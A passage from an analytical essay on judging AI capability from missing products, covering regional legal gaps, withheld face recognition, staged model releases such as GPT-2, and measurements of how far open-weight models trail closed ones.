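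Because both devices are in the same country, this comparison avoids most of the problems of comparing Europe with America. It also helps answer the suspicion, raised in mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), that Apple had not finished the assistant, which still lacked many languages, and used the EU as an excuse. A lack of German support could explain a delay in Germany, but not why iPhone users in France or English-speaking Ireland had to wait.

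### A skin tool approved in Europe

Medical regulators, unlike privacy and competition regulators, may demand evidence that a product works before anyone can sell it. In May 2021 Google announced DermAssist, a tool that suggests possible matches from 288 skin conditions based on three photos and the user's answers to some questions. It had a CE mark as a Class I medical device, which signals compliance with EU rules. The US Food and Drug Administration had not evaluated it, and Google did not offer it in the United States.

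This gap is weaker evidence about ability than the others, because a missing medical product can reflect real doubts about what the system can do. A medical regulator may well ask whether a diagnosis is right, whereas Illinois does not require a robot dog to recognize faces accurately. The dermatology tool's European mark doesn't show whether it would have passed an American review, because Class I is the lowest-risk category, in which manufacturers usually declare for themselves that they comply. Google researchers reported in 2020 that an earlier system matched dermatologists on 26 common conditions, but few of the patients in their test had dark skin.

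American law also can't be the whole explanation, because Google gave the tool only a limited release even where it had approval.

### Bans, doubts and bargaining

A company that blames the law for a missing product may mean that the law forbids it, that the company is unsure whether the law allows it, or that it hopes to get the law changed. The law forbids selling a diagnostic device without a required clearance, and Baltimore used to forbid most private face recognition. Google's precaution with Nest cameras responds to uncertainty about the law, since the Illinois act allows face scans with written consent.

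Apple and EU regulators disagree about which of these applies to Siri AI. Apple says the regulators' reading of the DMA would force the company to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. It proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could reach the same features safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but says the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, refused.

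The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple" from launching new products in Europe. He said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). The two accounts can be reconciled, because the DMA does not ban Siri AI but attaches a condition that Apple was unwilling to meet at launch.

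Others, including the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, think Apple was using the delay to put pressure on Brussels (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). Apple had a motive. It had asked the EU to repeal the DMA in September 2025, partly because of delayed features, and Regnier told AP (2025) that the Commission had "absolutely no intention" of doing so. The timing of Apple's later change in tone also fits this view. In June 2026 Apple accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively, but by October it was describing its own work with the EU as constructive (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). mobiFlip attributes the improvement to a settlement over alternative app stores, which has little to do with voice assistants.

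Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the delay was punitive and said the company had tried hard to avoid it, according to Gadget Hacks. Apple released Live Translation in the EU after about three months, although the DMA was still in force, which suggests that at least some of the delays come from real engineering work. A company can also sincerely object to a rule and still use its customers' annoyance as leverage.

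Which explanation is right affects q, the probability that a single obstacle is holding back every developer. A ban that covers all of them raises q. Doubt about a law affects companies unevenly, since a large company has more to lose from a class action than a startup with no assets. Bargaining may involve only one company, and the DMA's duties apply only to gatekeepers. mobiFlip points out that Google offers its Gemini assistant in the EU without certain extras. If no small company offered an assistant with comparable extras either, the DMA would be a poor explanation for their absence.

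### How long the gaps last

The table gives the time between a product's launch elsewhere and its arrival in the place where it was missing. "At least" marks a gap with no known end, measured to the latest date on which the product was still missing.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Missing from | Length of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's art selfie matching | December 2017 | Illinois, Texas | At least 1 month |
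| Familiar-face alerts on Nest cameras | By January 2018 | Illinois | At least 7 years |
| Sony's Aibo | September 2018 | Illinois | At least 5 years 5 months |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | EU | At least 6 months |
| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | EU | At least 12 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | EU | 5 months |
| Live Translation on AirPods | September 2025 | EU | 3 months |
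| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | EU | At least 7 weeks |

Siri AI was still missing in the EU on November 2, 2026, and Gurman did not expect it before 2027. mobiFlip guessed spring 2027, which would make the delay about as long as Apple Intelligence's. The dispute has also kept the HomeView, a tablet with a speaker that Apple marketed around Siri AI, off the EU market.

Only two of the eight gaps have a known end, and both were short. Their average, four months, is far too low an estimate because the longest gaps are still open. A forecaster should also count the open gaps, at their length so far.

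Products held back in Illinois have stayed unavailable much longer than most of those held back in Europe. One likely reason is that a company can negotiate with a single regulator in Brussels, whereas nobody in Illinois can promise that private citizens won't sue. The EU also has roughly 35 times as many people as Illinois, so a company has more reason to do the extra engineering needed to comply with its laws.

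### When no region is left to compare

Outsiders know about all these cases because the product was available somewhere. Google also blocked the art selfie feature outside the United States, according to ABA Journal's *Google app feature matching selfies to art is blocked in 2 states*. If Congress had made the Illinois act national law and Google had reacted the same way, nobody could have used the feature, and its absence would have looked like evidence that Google couldn't build it.

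A local law can have the same effect if a company finds it easier to follow one rule everywhere. This happened for a few weeks in June 2026, when Anthropic responded to the US order by shutting off Claude Fable 5 for everyone. The only reason people knew the model worked was that it had been on sale for three days before the shutdown.

Regional gaps can't show how often a law explains why a product is missing worldwide. If a law banned a product everywhere, forecasters would need other evidence that AI could do the task, such as a research paper or a demonstration. The law alone would not be enough, since legislators sometimes ban things that nobody can do yet, as many countries did with human cloning.

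## Face recognition held back for fear of the public reaction

In 2011 most American states had no law against a face search engine, a service that identifies a stranger from a photograph, but Google held one back. Eric Schmidt's statement in May of that year is the earliest clear sign that a large company had the capability. The reporter Kashmir Hill told Allyn that Schmidt had described it as the one technology Google developed and then decided to hold back, and that he worried about what a dictator might do with it.

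His statement is good evidence that Google had a system, but it doesn't show how well the system worked. An executive also has some reason to exaggerate, because a company that claims to have withheld a powerful technology looks both capable and responsible. Tests of other developers' systems from the same years give a better idea of what was possible.

### How face search works

A face search has three steps:

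1. Software finds the face in a photo and crops it out.
2. A second program turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, known as a template or faceprint. Developers train this program on many photos of the same people, so that two photos of one person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones.
3. The system compares the new list with stored lists made from other photos, and shows the closest matches.

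The first two steps depend only on the software and the quality of the photo. However good the software is, the third step also needs a database that contains a picture of the person, along with a name or a link to a web page.

Computing power was not much of an obstacle. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports on tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The most accurate algorithm produced a template of 1,024 bytes, so templates for 30 billion photos would take up about 31 terabytes and fit on a handful of hard drives. The fastest of the accurate algorithms searched a million faces in 4 milliseconds. At that speed, searching 30 billion would take two minutes on one processor core, or about a second on 120 cores, which a small startup could afford.

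### How accurate the matching was

NIST runs developers' algorithms on photos they have never seen. In each search below, the database contains a different photo of the person being searched for. The third column gives the share of searches in which the best algorithm failed to rank that person first, which matters when a human will look through the results. The last column shows results under a strict threshold, at which only one in a thousand searches for people not in the database produces a false match. A system that announces names without a human check needs a threshold about that strict.

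| Test | People in database | Right person not ranked first | Right person missed at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.6 million | About 5% | – |
| 2013 | 1.6 million | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| 2018, same photos as 2013 | 1.6 million | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| 2018, harder photos | 12 million | 0.45% | 10.7% |

The 2010 figure comes from NIST (2018) and the rest from Grother and colleagues. Nearly all the improvement came after 2013, as developers replaced older methods with convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples what to look for in an image. By 2018 at least 28 developers had an algorithm that beat the best one from 2013. Several companies that said they could recognize faces did not enter the test, so the best result in each year shows the least the technology could do.

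These results are for police mugshots, which are much easier to recognize than snapshots of people walking past. NIST's *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve*, from June 2014, reports that searches with webcam images failed about three times as often as searches with better photos, and that no algorithm handled them well. It also says that an app for identifying strangers from photos is "not quite ready for your smart phone." Unless Google was far ahead of everyone else, its 2011 system probably worked on clear, frontal photos and often failed on others.

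A larger database makes matching harder, but only slowly. On the harder 2018 photos, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.27 percent of searches among 640,000 people and 0.45 percent among 12 million. The database was 19 times larger, and the error rate did not even double. Grother and colleagues describe the growth with a power law,

$$\text{miss rate} \approx a N^{b}$$

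where N is the number of people, a is a constant and b is about 0.17 for that algorithm. If the same curve continued to 1.2 billion people, a hundred times more than NIST tested, the miss rate would be about 1 percent. Nobody has published a test on that scale, so this is only a rough guide.

Larger databases cause more trouble at the strict threshold because they contain more lookalikes. The table exaggerates this effect, since the photos in the last row were also harder to match. Still, the 2018 figures suggest that a website that let users pick from a list of matches was much easier to build than glasses that spoke a stranger's name.

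Accuracy has improved since then. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that the share of searches that failed to rank the right person first was approaching 0.1 percent among 12 million people. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15 percent at the strict threshold, though the database may have been a different size.

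### Facebook's app for its own employees

Facebook built a face recognition app for its employees in 2015 and 2016, according to Gizmodo's *Wow, Facebook Really Made a Facial Recognition App for Its Employees*. An employee could point a phone at someone and see that person's name and profile picture. The public heard about the app only in November 2019, after Facebook had dropped it.

Hill later reported in The New York Times on a demonstration at Facebook's headquarters in early 2017. An engineer sat in a conference room with a phone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap. He turned toward a colleague across the table, and a couple of seconds later the phone spoke the colleague's name.

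Facebook and its former employees disagree about how many people the technology could identify. Anonymous sources told Business Insider that one version could have found anyone on Facebook if it had enough data. A company spokesperson denied this to CNET and said the app recognized only employees and any of their friends who had turned on face recognition. The demonstration with the hat is consistent with both accounts, because the man identified in it worked for Facebook.

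Both accounts could be true. The spokesperson described which faces Facebook had given the app to compare, while the sources described what the app could do with more. Facebook already had the names and photos of more than a billion people, so it could have expanded the database. It is less certain that the matching would have stayed accurate among a billion people, especially since the app gave a single name instead of a list.

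Facebook's reasons for holding back became clearer later. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the New York Times reported that engineers at Google and Facebook had built tools that they claimed could name any face, but neither company had released its tool. At an internal meeting in 2021, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Meta (Facebook's new name), discussed face recognition that could identify someone at a dinner party. He called it "hugely controversial" and said the company needed to debate wide access to it with the public.

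By then the company had legal reasons too. Gizmodo mentions a $5 billion fine from the US Federal Trade Commission and new requirements on face recognition, and Facebook had also been sued under the Illinois face-scan law. But the app predates the fine, and Bosworth was talking about controversy, so fear of the public reaction was probably a large part of the reason.

### The small companies that went ahead

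The first well-known service that let ordinary people identify strangers from a photo was FindFace, an app launched by the Russian company NTechLab in February 2016. It compared a photo with profile pictures on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. A Russian photographer, Egor Tsvetkov, took pictures of strangers on the St. Petersburg metro and used the app to find many of their profiles. NTechLab closed the public service in 2018 and concentrated on governments and businesses.

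Clearview AI, an American startup led by the Australian engineer Hoan Ton-That, began in 2017. It copied photos from social media without asking the people in them and built an app to search them. Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* puts the collection at 30 billion photos. Hill learned of the company in 2019 from a legal memo about an app that could identify anyone from a picture, and published the first major story about it in January 2020. According to that story, the Indiana State Police had started using the app in February 2019, so police were using it for almost a year while most people did not know it existed.

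PimEyes, the Polish face-search website, sold the same kind of search to anyone. By June 2020 journalists were warning that stalkers could use it. At a public talk at Harvard about her 2023 book on Clearview, Hill uploaded a photo of herself to PimEyes and got more than a dozen other photos of her, with links to where they had appeared and no lookalikes among them. The site then had 2.8 billion faces in its database and cost about $30 a month. The result was impressive, but one search for a well-known journalist is weaker evidence of accuracy than NIST's thousands of searches.

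Hill told the Harvard audience that Clearview had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one," and NIST's figures support her. At least 28 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from 2013, so a startup in 2018 could match faces well without a new method. It still had to choose or build its software carefully, because the worst entries in the 2018 test failed more than half the time.

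The newcomers' more important contribution was the photos. If c is the share of strangers who have a photo in the database and m is the miss rate, the chance of finding a random stranger is

$$P(\text{found}) = c\,(1-m)$$

Suppose a database covers 10 percent of the people a user might meet. The best algorithm of 2013, which missed 4.1 percent of matches, would identify about 9.6 percent of strangers. Switching to the best algorithm of 2018 would raise that share only to about 10 percent, while keeping the old algorithm and expanding the database to cover 80 percent of people would raise it to 77 percent. These estimates use miss rates for mugshots and ignore the small effect of a bigger database, so they overstate how well the older software would have worked, especially since it did badly on casual photos. Even so, large companies already had most of the photos, and a newcomer could get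 them by copying web pages that the large companies had decided not to search for faces.

### How long the delay lasted

*Catch-up time* is the time between one developer first demonstrating a capability and anyone making it generally available. For face recognition, it depends on which system counts as the first demonstration and which service counts as generally available.

| Starting point | FindFace, Russia (February 2016) | Clearview, Indiana police (February 2019) | PimEyes, worldwide (by June 2020) |
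|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's statement, May 2011 | 4 years 9 months | 7 years 9 months | At most 9 years 1 month |
| Facebook's app, 2015 to 2016 | About 1 year at most | 2 to 4 years | At most 3½ to 5½ years |

The first row probably overstates how long restraint alone delayed the product. Google had some form of the technology in 2011, but the large gains in accuracy came later, so part of the delay was due to the software. The second row is a fairer comparison, since Facebook built its app while the new methods were spreading. Facebook's app may even have come after FindFace, in which case the public in Russia had the capability before Facebook's engineers did.

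The police column also needs a caveat, because police were searching official photos well before Clearview. Grother and colleagues mention that investigators used face recognition to identify a murder suspect in June 2018, after a shooting at a newspaper. Clearview let police search for people who had never been arrested or applied for a driving license. Some departments may also have tried Clearview a few months before Indiana's did.

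Police got Clearview more than a year before PimEyes attracted wide attention as a public website. In Russia, by contrast, NTechLab launched a public app first and then moved toward government customers. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a controversial tool will always reach the police first, although a company that fears a public reaction has a reason to start with customers who will keep quiet.

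### What an observer in 2015 would have concluded

Someone judging by products alone in 2015 would have concluded that AI could not identify a stranger from a photo. No large company offered such a service, even though people would obviously have used it. NIST's 2014 comment about phones would have strengthened that conclusion. FindFace showed that it was wrong within about a year.

The observer would have been partly right about the years before that. In 2013 the best algorithms still struggled with webcam images, so AI probably couldn't reliably name strangers from casual snapshots. It gained that ability sometime in the next few years, but the market looked exactly the same, so the observer couldn't have detected the change from the absence of a product.

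The observer's conclusion also depended on which product they looked for. Face recognition was on sale throughout. According to NIST, governments were already using it to catch people who applied for a second passport under a false name, and 16 organizations entered algorithms in its 2013 test. The only thing missing was a service that let the public identify strangers. An observer who noticed this could have asked what such a service needed that a passport office did not. It needed photos of everyone and a company willing to use them.

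The worst mistake would have been to treat each large company's silence as separate evidence. Hill told the Harvard audience that technology companies "had all agreed" that nobody should build an app for identifying strangers. She presumably meant a shared understanding, since there is no sign of a formal agreement, but either way the companies' silences were not independent. In the earlier example of five companies, an 80 percent chance of common restraint raises the probability that the capability exists from 3 percent to 45 percent, close to the observer's starting 50 percent.

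In 2015, an observer would have had some basis for putting the chance that Google would hold back the technology, if it had it, at 80 percent, because Schmidt had already said publicly that Google had it and why it was holding it back. His remark should also have raised the observer's prior that the technology existed. If it had raised that prior to 80 percent, the missing product would have lowered it only to 76 percent.

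The absence of a product from small firms that did not follow the norm against releasing face recognition was stronger evidence that the technology was not ready than its absence from Google, provided that the small firms had good software and a way to get the photos. An observer in 2015 could have known that the first public service was more likely to come from such a firm than from Google, and could have watched those firms more closely, even though nobody could have known that NTechLab would be the first to attract wide attention.

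The absence of a product can also suggest that it is dangerous. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told Allyn that people should learn something when large companies resist a product "even when there's so much money to be made." His inference works only if the companies could have built the product, which the 2015 observer would have doubted.

### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

Once Clearview and PimEyes were selling face search, its absence from Google's and Meta's products no longer suggested that AI couldn't do it. The large companies still held back. Allyn reported in 2023 that most people who followed Silicon Valley thought these companies would eventually release it too, as they had released chatbots after ChatGPT. But Clearview faced a backlash from technology companies and privacy advocates, and regulators in Europe and Australia fined it. A company that releases a product first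 makes release safer for its rivals only if the public gets used to the product, and many people did not get used to face search. Meta shut down Facebook's older photo-tagging system in 2021, and some chatbots still decline to name faces.

In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, possibly that year. Meta called the feature NameTag internally. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, quickly asked the Federal Trade Commission and state officials to block the plan, and three senators demanded details from Mark Zuckerberg in March (Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026)).

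*Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) summarizes internal Meta documents that described a "dynamic political environment" that could leave the feature's critics preoccupied. A company that plans to launch while its critics are busy is treating their reaction as the obstacle. The documents are unusually direct evidence of restraint for reputational reasons, since outsiders mostly have to guess at the motive.

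On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that much of the software was already on people's phones. It had found code for NameTag in the Meta AI app, which owners of the glasses use, and Meta had been adding that code since January. According to Horne, the app contained three AI models. One detected faces, another cropped them, and the third turned them into biometric data to compare with faceprints stored on the phone. These are the same steps as in any face search, but with a much smaller database. A version from May seemed to rename the feature "Connections" and invited users to remember people they had met.

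Meta had not switched any of it on. The company said that it was only exploring such features, had shipped nothing to consumers and had made "no final decision." People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, though probably fewer phones had the code, since some people delete apps or never update them. Meta had still distributed the main parts of a face recognition system to millions of people while the product was effectively absent from the market.

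According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report and denied that the two were connected. *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credits public pressure. The timing makes Meta's denial hard to believe, though it isn't proof. Either way, Meta could still build face recognition after deleting the code, but someone who examined the app a week later would have found less evidence of that ability.

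The code is weaker evidence of how well the feature worked. It shows that Meta had built the parts, but not how often the system identified the right person when the glasses were moving and the light was poor. Matching a face against a few hundred acquaintances is also far easier than matching it against everyone on Facebook, so a working NameTag would not show that Meta could identify strangers. Facebook's earlier app and the public services are better evidence of that.

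In July 2026, a month after the removal, Bosworth confirmed in an interview that Meta was still considering face identification for the glasses (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said that blind people's most common request was to know who was in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries wanted help remembering people they had met. He stressed that both groups were asking about people they already knew, and that Meta did not intend to build a central database of faces.

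This narrower version might provoke less anger, because it helps people with disabilities and identifies the wearer's friends but not strangers. If Meta releases it, a reviewer could easily conclude that the technology isn't good enough to recognize strangers, when in fact Meta left them out of the database.

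## Staged model releases and how quickly others caught up

Face search took years to reach the public after Google said it had built the technology. Developers have also held back text generators, image generators and chatbots, but in most of those cases someone else offered a rough equivalent within months. These dates are also easier to establish, because the developer usually published a paper or blog post about the model it was withholding.

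### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology." OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, then larger ones over the next nine months. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

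| Size of GPT-2 | Released by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February 2019 |
| 355 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 |

*Staged release* means making a model available in steps, based on size, features or user group. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (OpenAI, 2019), as quoted by VentureBeat, explains that larger models tend to write more reliably, which also makes them more useful to someone with bad intentions. OpenAI released the smaller models first so that it could study the risks and use what it learned to decide about the next size.

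Other groups had replicated GPT-2 well before OpenAI finished releasing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, yet nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. The groups' decisions were not independent. The software company Hugging Face had openly adopted an approach similar to OpenAI's, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with its own text generator, Grover. The groups held back because of a norm only six months old, though no law required them to.

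Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full GPT-2 model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In an *Addendum* he conceded that his model was not identical to OpenAI's, because he didn't have all the details, and that he had let test data mix with his training data. An outsider counting the groups that had GPT-2 might therefore have counted too many.

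In August, two master's students at Brown University released a model the same size as the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no earlier experience in language modeling. They adapted the published code for Grover, collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, removed duplicates, and trained the model on computing time that would have cost about $50,000 but that Google provided. On most of the standard datasets, it predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They argued that withholding the model offered little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

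The catch-up time was therefore about six months. But the students' model added less to what was public than that suggests, because OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version the same week. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small difference between the top two as a reason to release the full model in November. Other developers had already released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give others a complete example of a staged release.

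Copying a model also gets cheaper with time. Willison (2024) reports in *28th May 2024* that anyone could by then train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

### Image generators in 2022

On April 6, 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and at first let only a limited group try it. Google announced two image generators, Imagen in May and Parti in June, and released neither. Both companies worried about fake and abusive pictures. Google's researchers also warned that a model trained on web images picks up the web's stereotypes.

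Stability AI, a London start-up, published Stable Diffusion on August 22, four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, three months after Imagen and two months after Parti. It had worked on the model with academics in Munich and another start-up, Runway. Anyone could download the model and run it on a good gaming computer. Midjourney, a small company, had opened its image generator to the public in July, although its pictures followed descriptions less closely at the time. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in September.

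These times depend on what counts as the same capability. Imagen could put readable words into a picture, for example on a shop sign, while Stable Diffusion usually garbled them. Stability AI released a model that could produce readable words, DeepFloyd IF, in April 2023, eleven months after Google announced Imagen. Someone who tried every public image generator in autumn 2022 could easily have concluded that AI couldn't write legible text in pictures, even though Google had published examples in May.

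### Chatbots before ChatGPT

In January 2020, Google described a chatbot called Meena. Its researchers asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. On the average of the two measures, Meena scored 79 percent, humans 86 percent and the best older chatbots 56 percent. Google did not release a public demo, citing concerns about safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and began letting small groups try a restricted version in August 2022.

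Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it. The company later said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Unlike the fear of misuse behind GPT-2's staged release, this reason disappears as soon as a rival releases something similar.

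OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. In December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told employees that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. Google nevertheless opened Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, to the public in March 2023. Anthropic launched Claude the same month.

Measured to ChatGPT's release, others took two years and ten months to catch up with Meena. However, Facebook released a chatbot called BlenderBot for anyone to download in April 2020, three months after Google described Meena. Few people outside the field noticed the release, but in Facebook's own test, three quarters of the evaluators said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot than with Meena. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA left Google and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots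 to the public two months before ChatGPT appeared.

| Withheld model | First shown | Who ended the restraint | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | Two students | 6 months |
| Meena | January 2020 | Facebook, or OpenAI with ChatGPT | 3 months, or 2 years 10 months |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | Character.AI, then OpenAI | 16 to 18 months |
| Early Claude | Spring 2022 (trained, not shown) | OpenAI | 6 to 8 months |
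| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stability AI | 4½ months |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Stability AI | 3 months, or 11 for readable words |
| Parti | June 2022 | Stability AI | 2 months |

These cases give a rough estimate of P(A | C), the probability of seeing no product although the capability exists. A year after the start date, one or two of the seven models still had no public equivalent, depending on whether BlenderBot counts, so the probability is between 14 and 29 percent. Stable Diffusion alone ended three of the waits, so there are fewer than seven independent cases. The sample is also biased toward short waits, because a capability that nobody has revealed can't appear in the table.

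### Whether "too dangerous to release" was publicity

Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, that academics who work on language were mostly negative. They objected that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had itself staged the release of Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

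The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave MIT Technology Review a different reason, one that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He expected AI researchers to need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and said OpenAI was creating one.

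GPT-2 was easy to copy, which supports the critics' view that it was not technically special. That doesn't settle whether the model was harmful, since people can misuse things that are easy to copy. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far," although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy or jihadist Islamism.

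OpenAI's report is itself an argument from silence, and not a strong one. A spammer who used GPT-2 had no reason to mention it. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text in tests, but the company said it was not accurate enough to use alone. Still, nine months passed without any large and obvious harm. Looking back in 2024, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*).

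The fears about image generators were better founded. In October 2023, fourteen months after Stable Diffusion's release, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that people were using freely available image models to make pictures of child sexual abuse.

OpenAI's announcement, like Schmidt's statement about face recognition, could have exaggerated how well the system worked. But outsiders could check GPT-2, and the capability was real, although OpenAI may have overstated the danger. The students' copy performed about as well as OpenAI had reported for its own model, and by November anyone could try the original.

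### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers now measure how quickly others catch up across many models at once. They compare *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with *closed* ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight release is a good end point for measuring the delay, because nobody can withdraw the model once people have copies.

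Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points. It had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the lag at 93 days on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model that day. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

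Epoch AI calculates its lag in three steps:

1. For each day in the period, take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Look back for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than it.
3. Count the days since then, and average the counts over the whole period.

The second step is generous to open-weight models because it only requires that the closed model be "not clearly better." Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results. It counts an open-weight model as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would have been six months.

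For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models had scored about 154 and led until February 5. If a near tie with them is good enough, Kimi was about two and a half months behind. If Kimi had to score higher than the leader, it was five months behind, because it would last have led just before November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5.

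Raschka measures the lag from the first day a public closed model reached the open-weight model's score, whereas Epoch AI measures it from the last day the leading closed model was no better. Suppose a closed model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 110 in March, and an open-weight model reaches 100 in May. Raschka's method gives a lag of four months and Epoch AI's gives two. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Launch-day figures therefore make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they usually are.

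A third method converts a gap in ability into time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organization that estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones, and the length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models needed to grow by that factor:

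$$\text{lag} = 5.5 \times \log_2(1.74) \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

The choice of tests can matter more than the method. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four other tests and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

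### Longer lags in cybersecurity and on private tests

The lag on one skill can be longer than the average lag across many. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on cybersecurity tests alone. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, which put it between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

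The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own cybersecurity tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

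Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are kept secret. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to raise its scores on those tests more than its underlying skill. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do more of this than closed ones, so its estimate of four months may be too low. For example, suppose public tests inflate an open-weight model's score by 4 points relative to closed models, and 8 points corresponds to six months. A measured gap of 8 points would then be a true gap of 12 points, or nine months.

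Part of the extra lag may come from the testing itself. People who run private tests often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, to avoid sending secret questions to the developer, and a badly configured copy will score lower than it should. AISI also used outside providers, made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

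### How long one developer can delay everyone else

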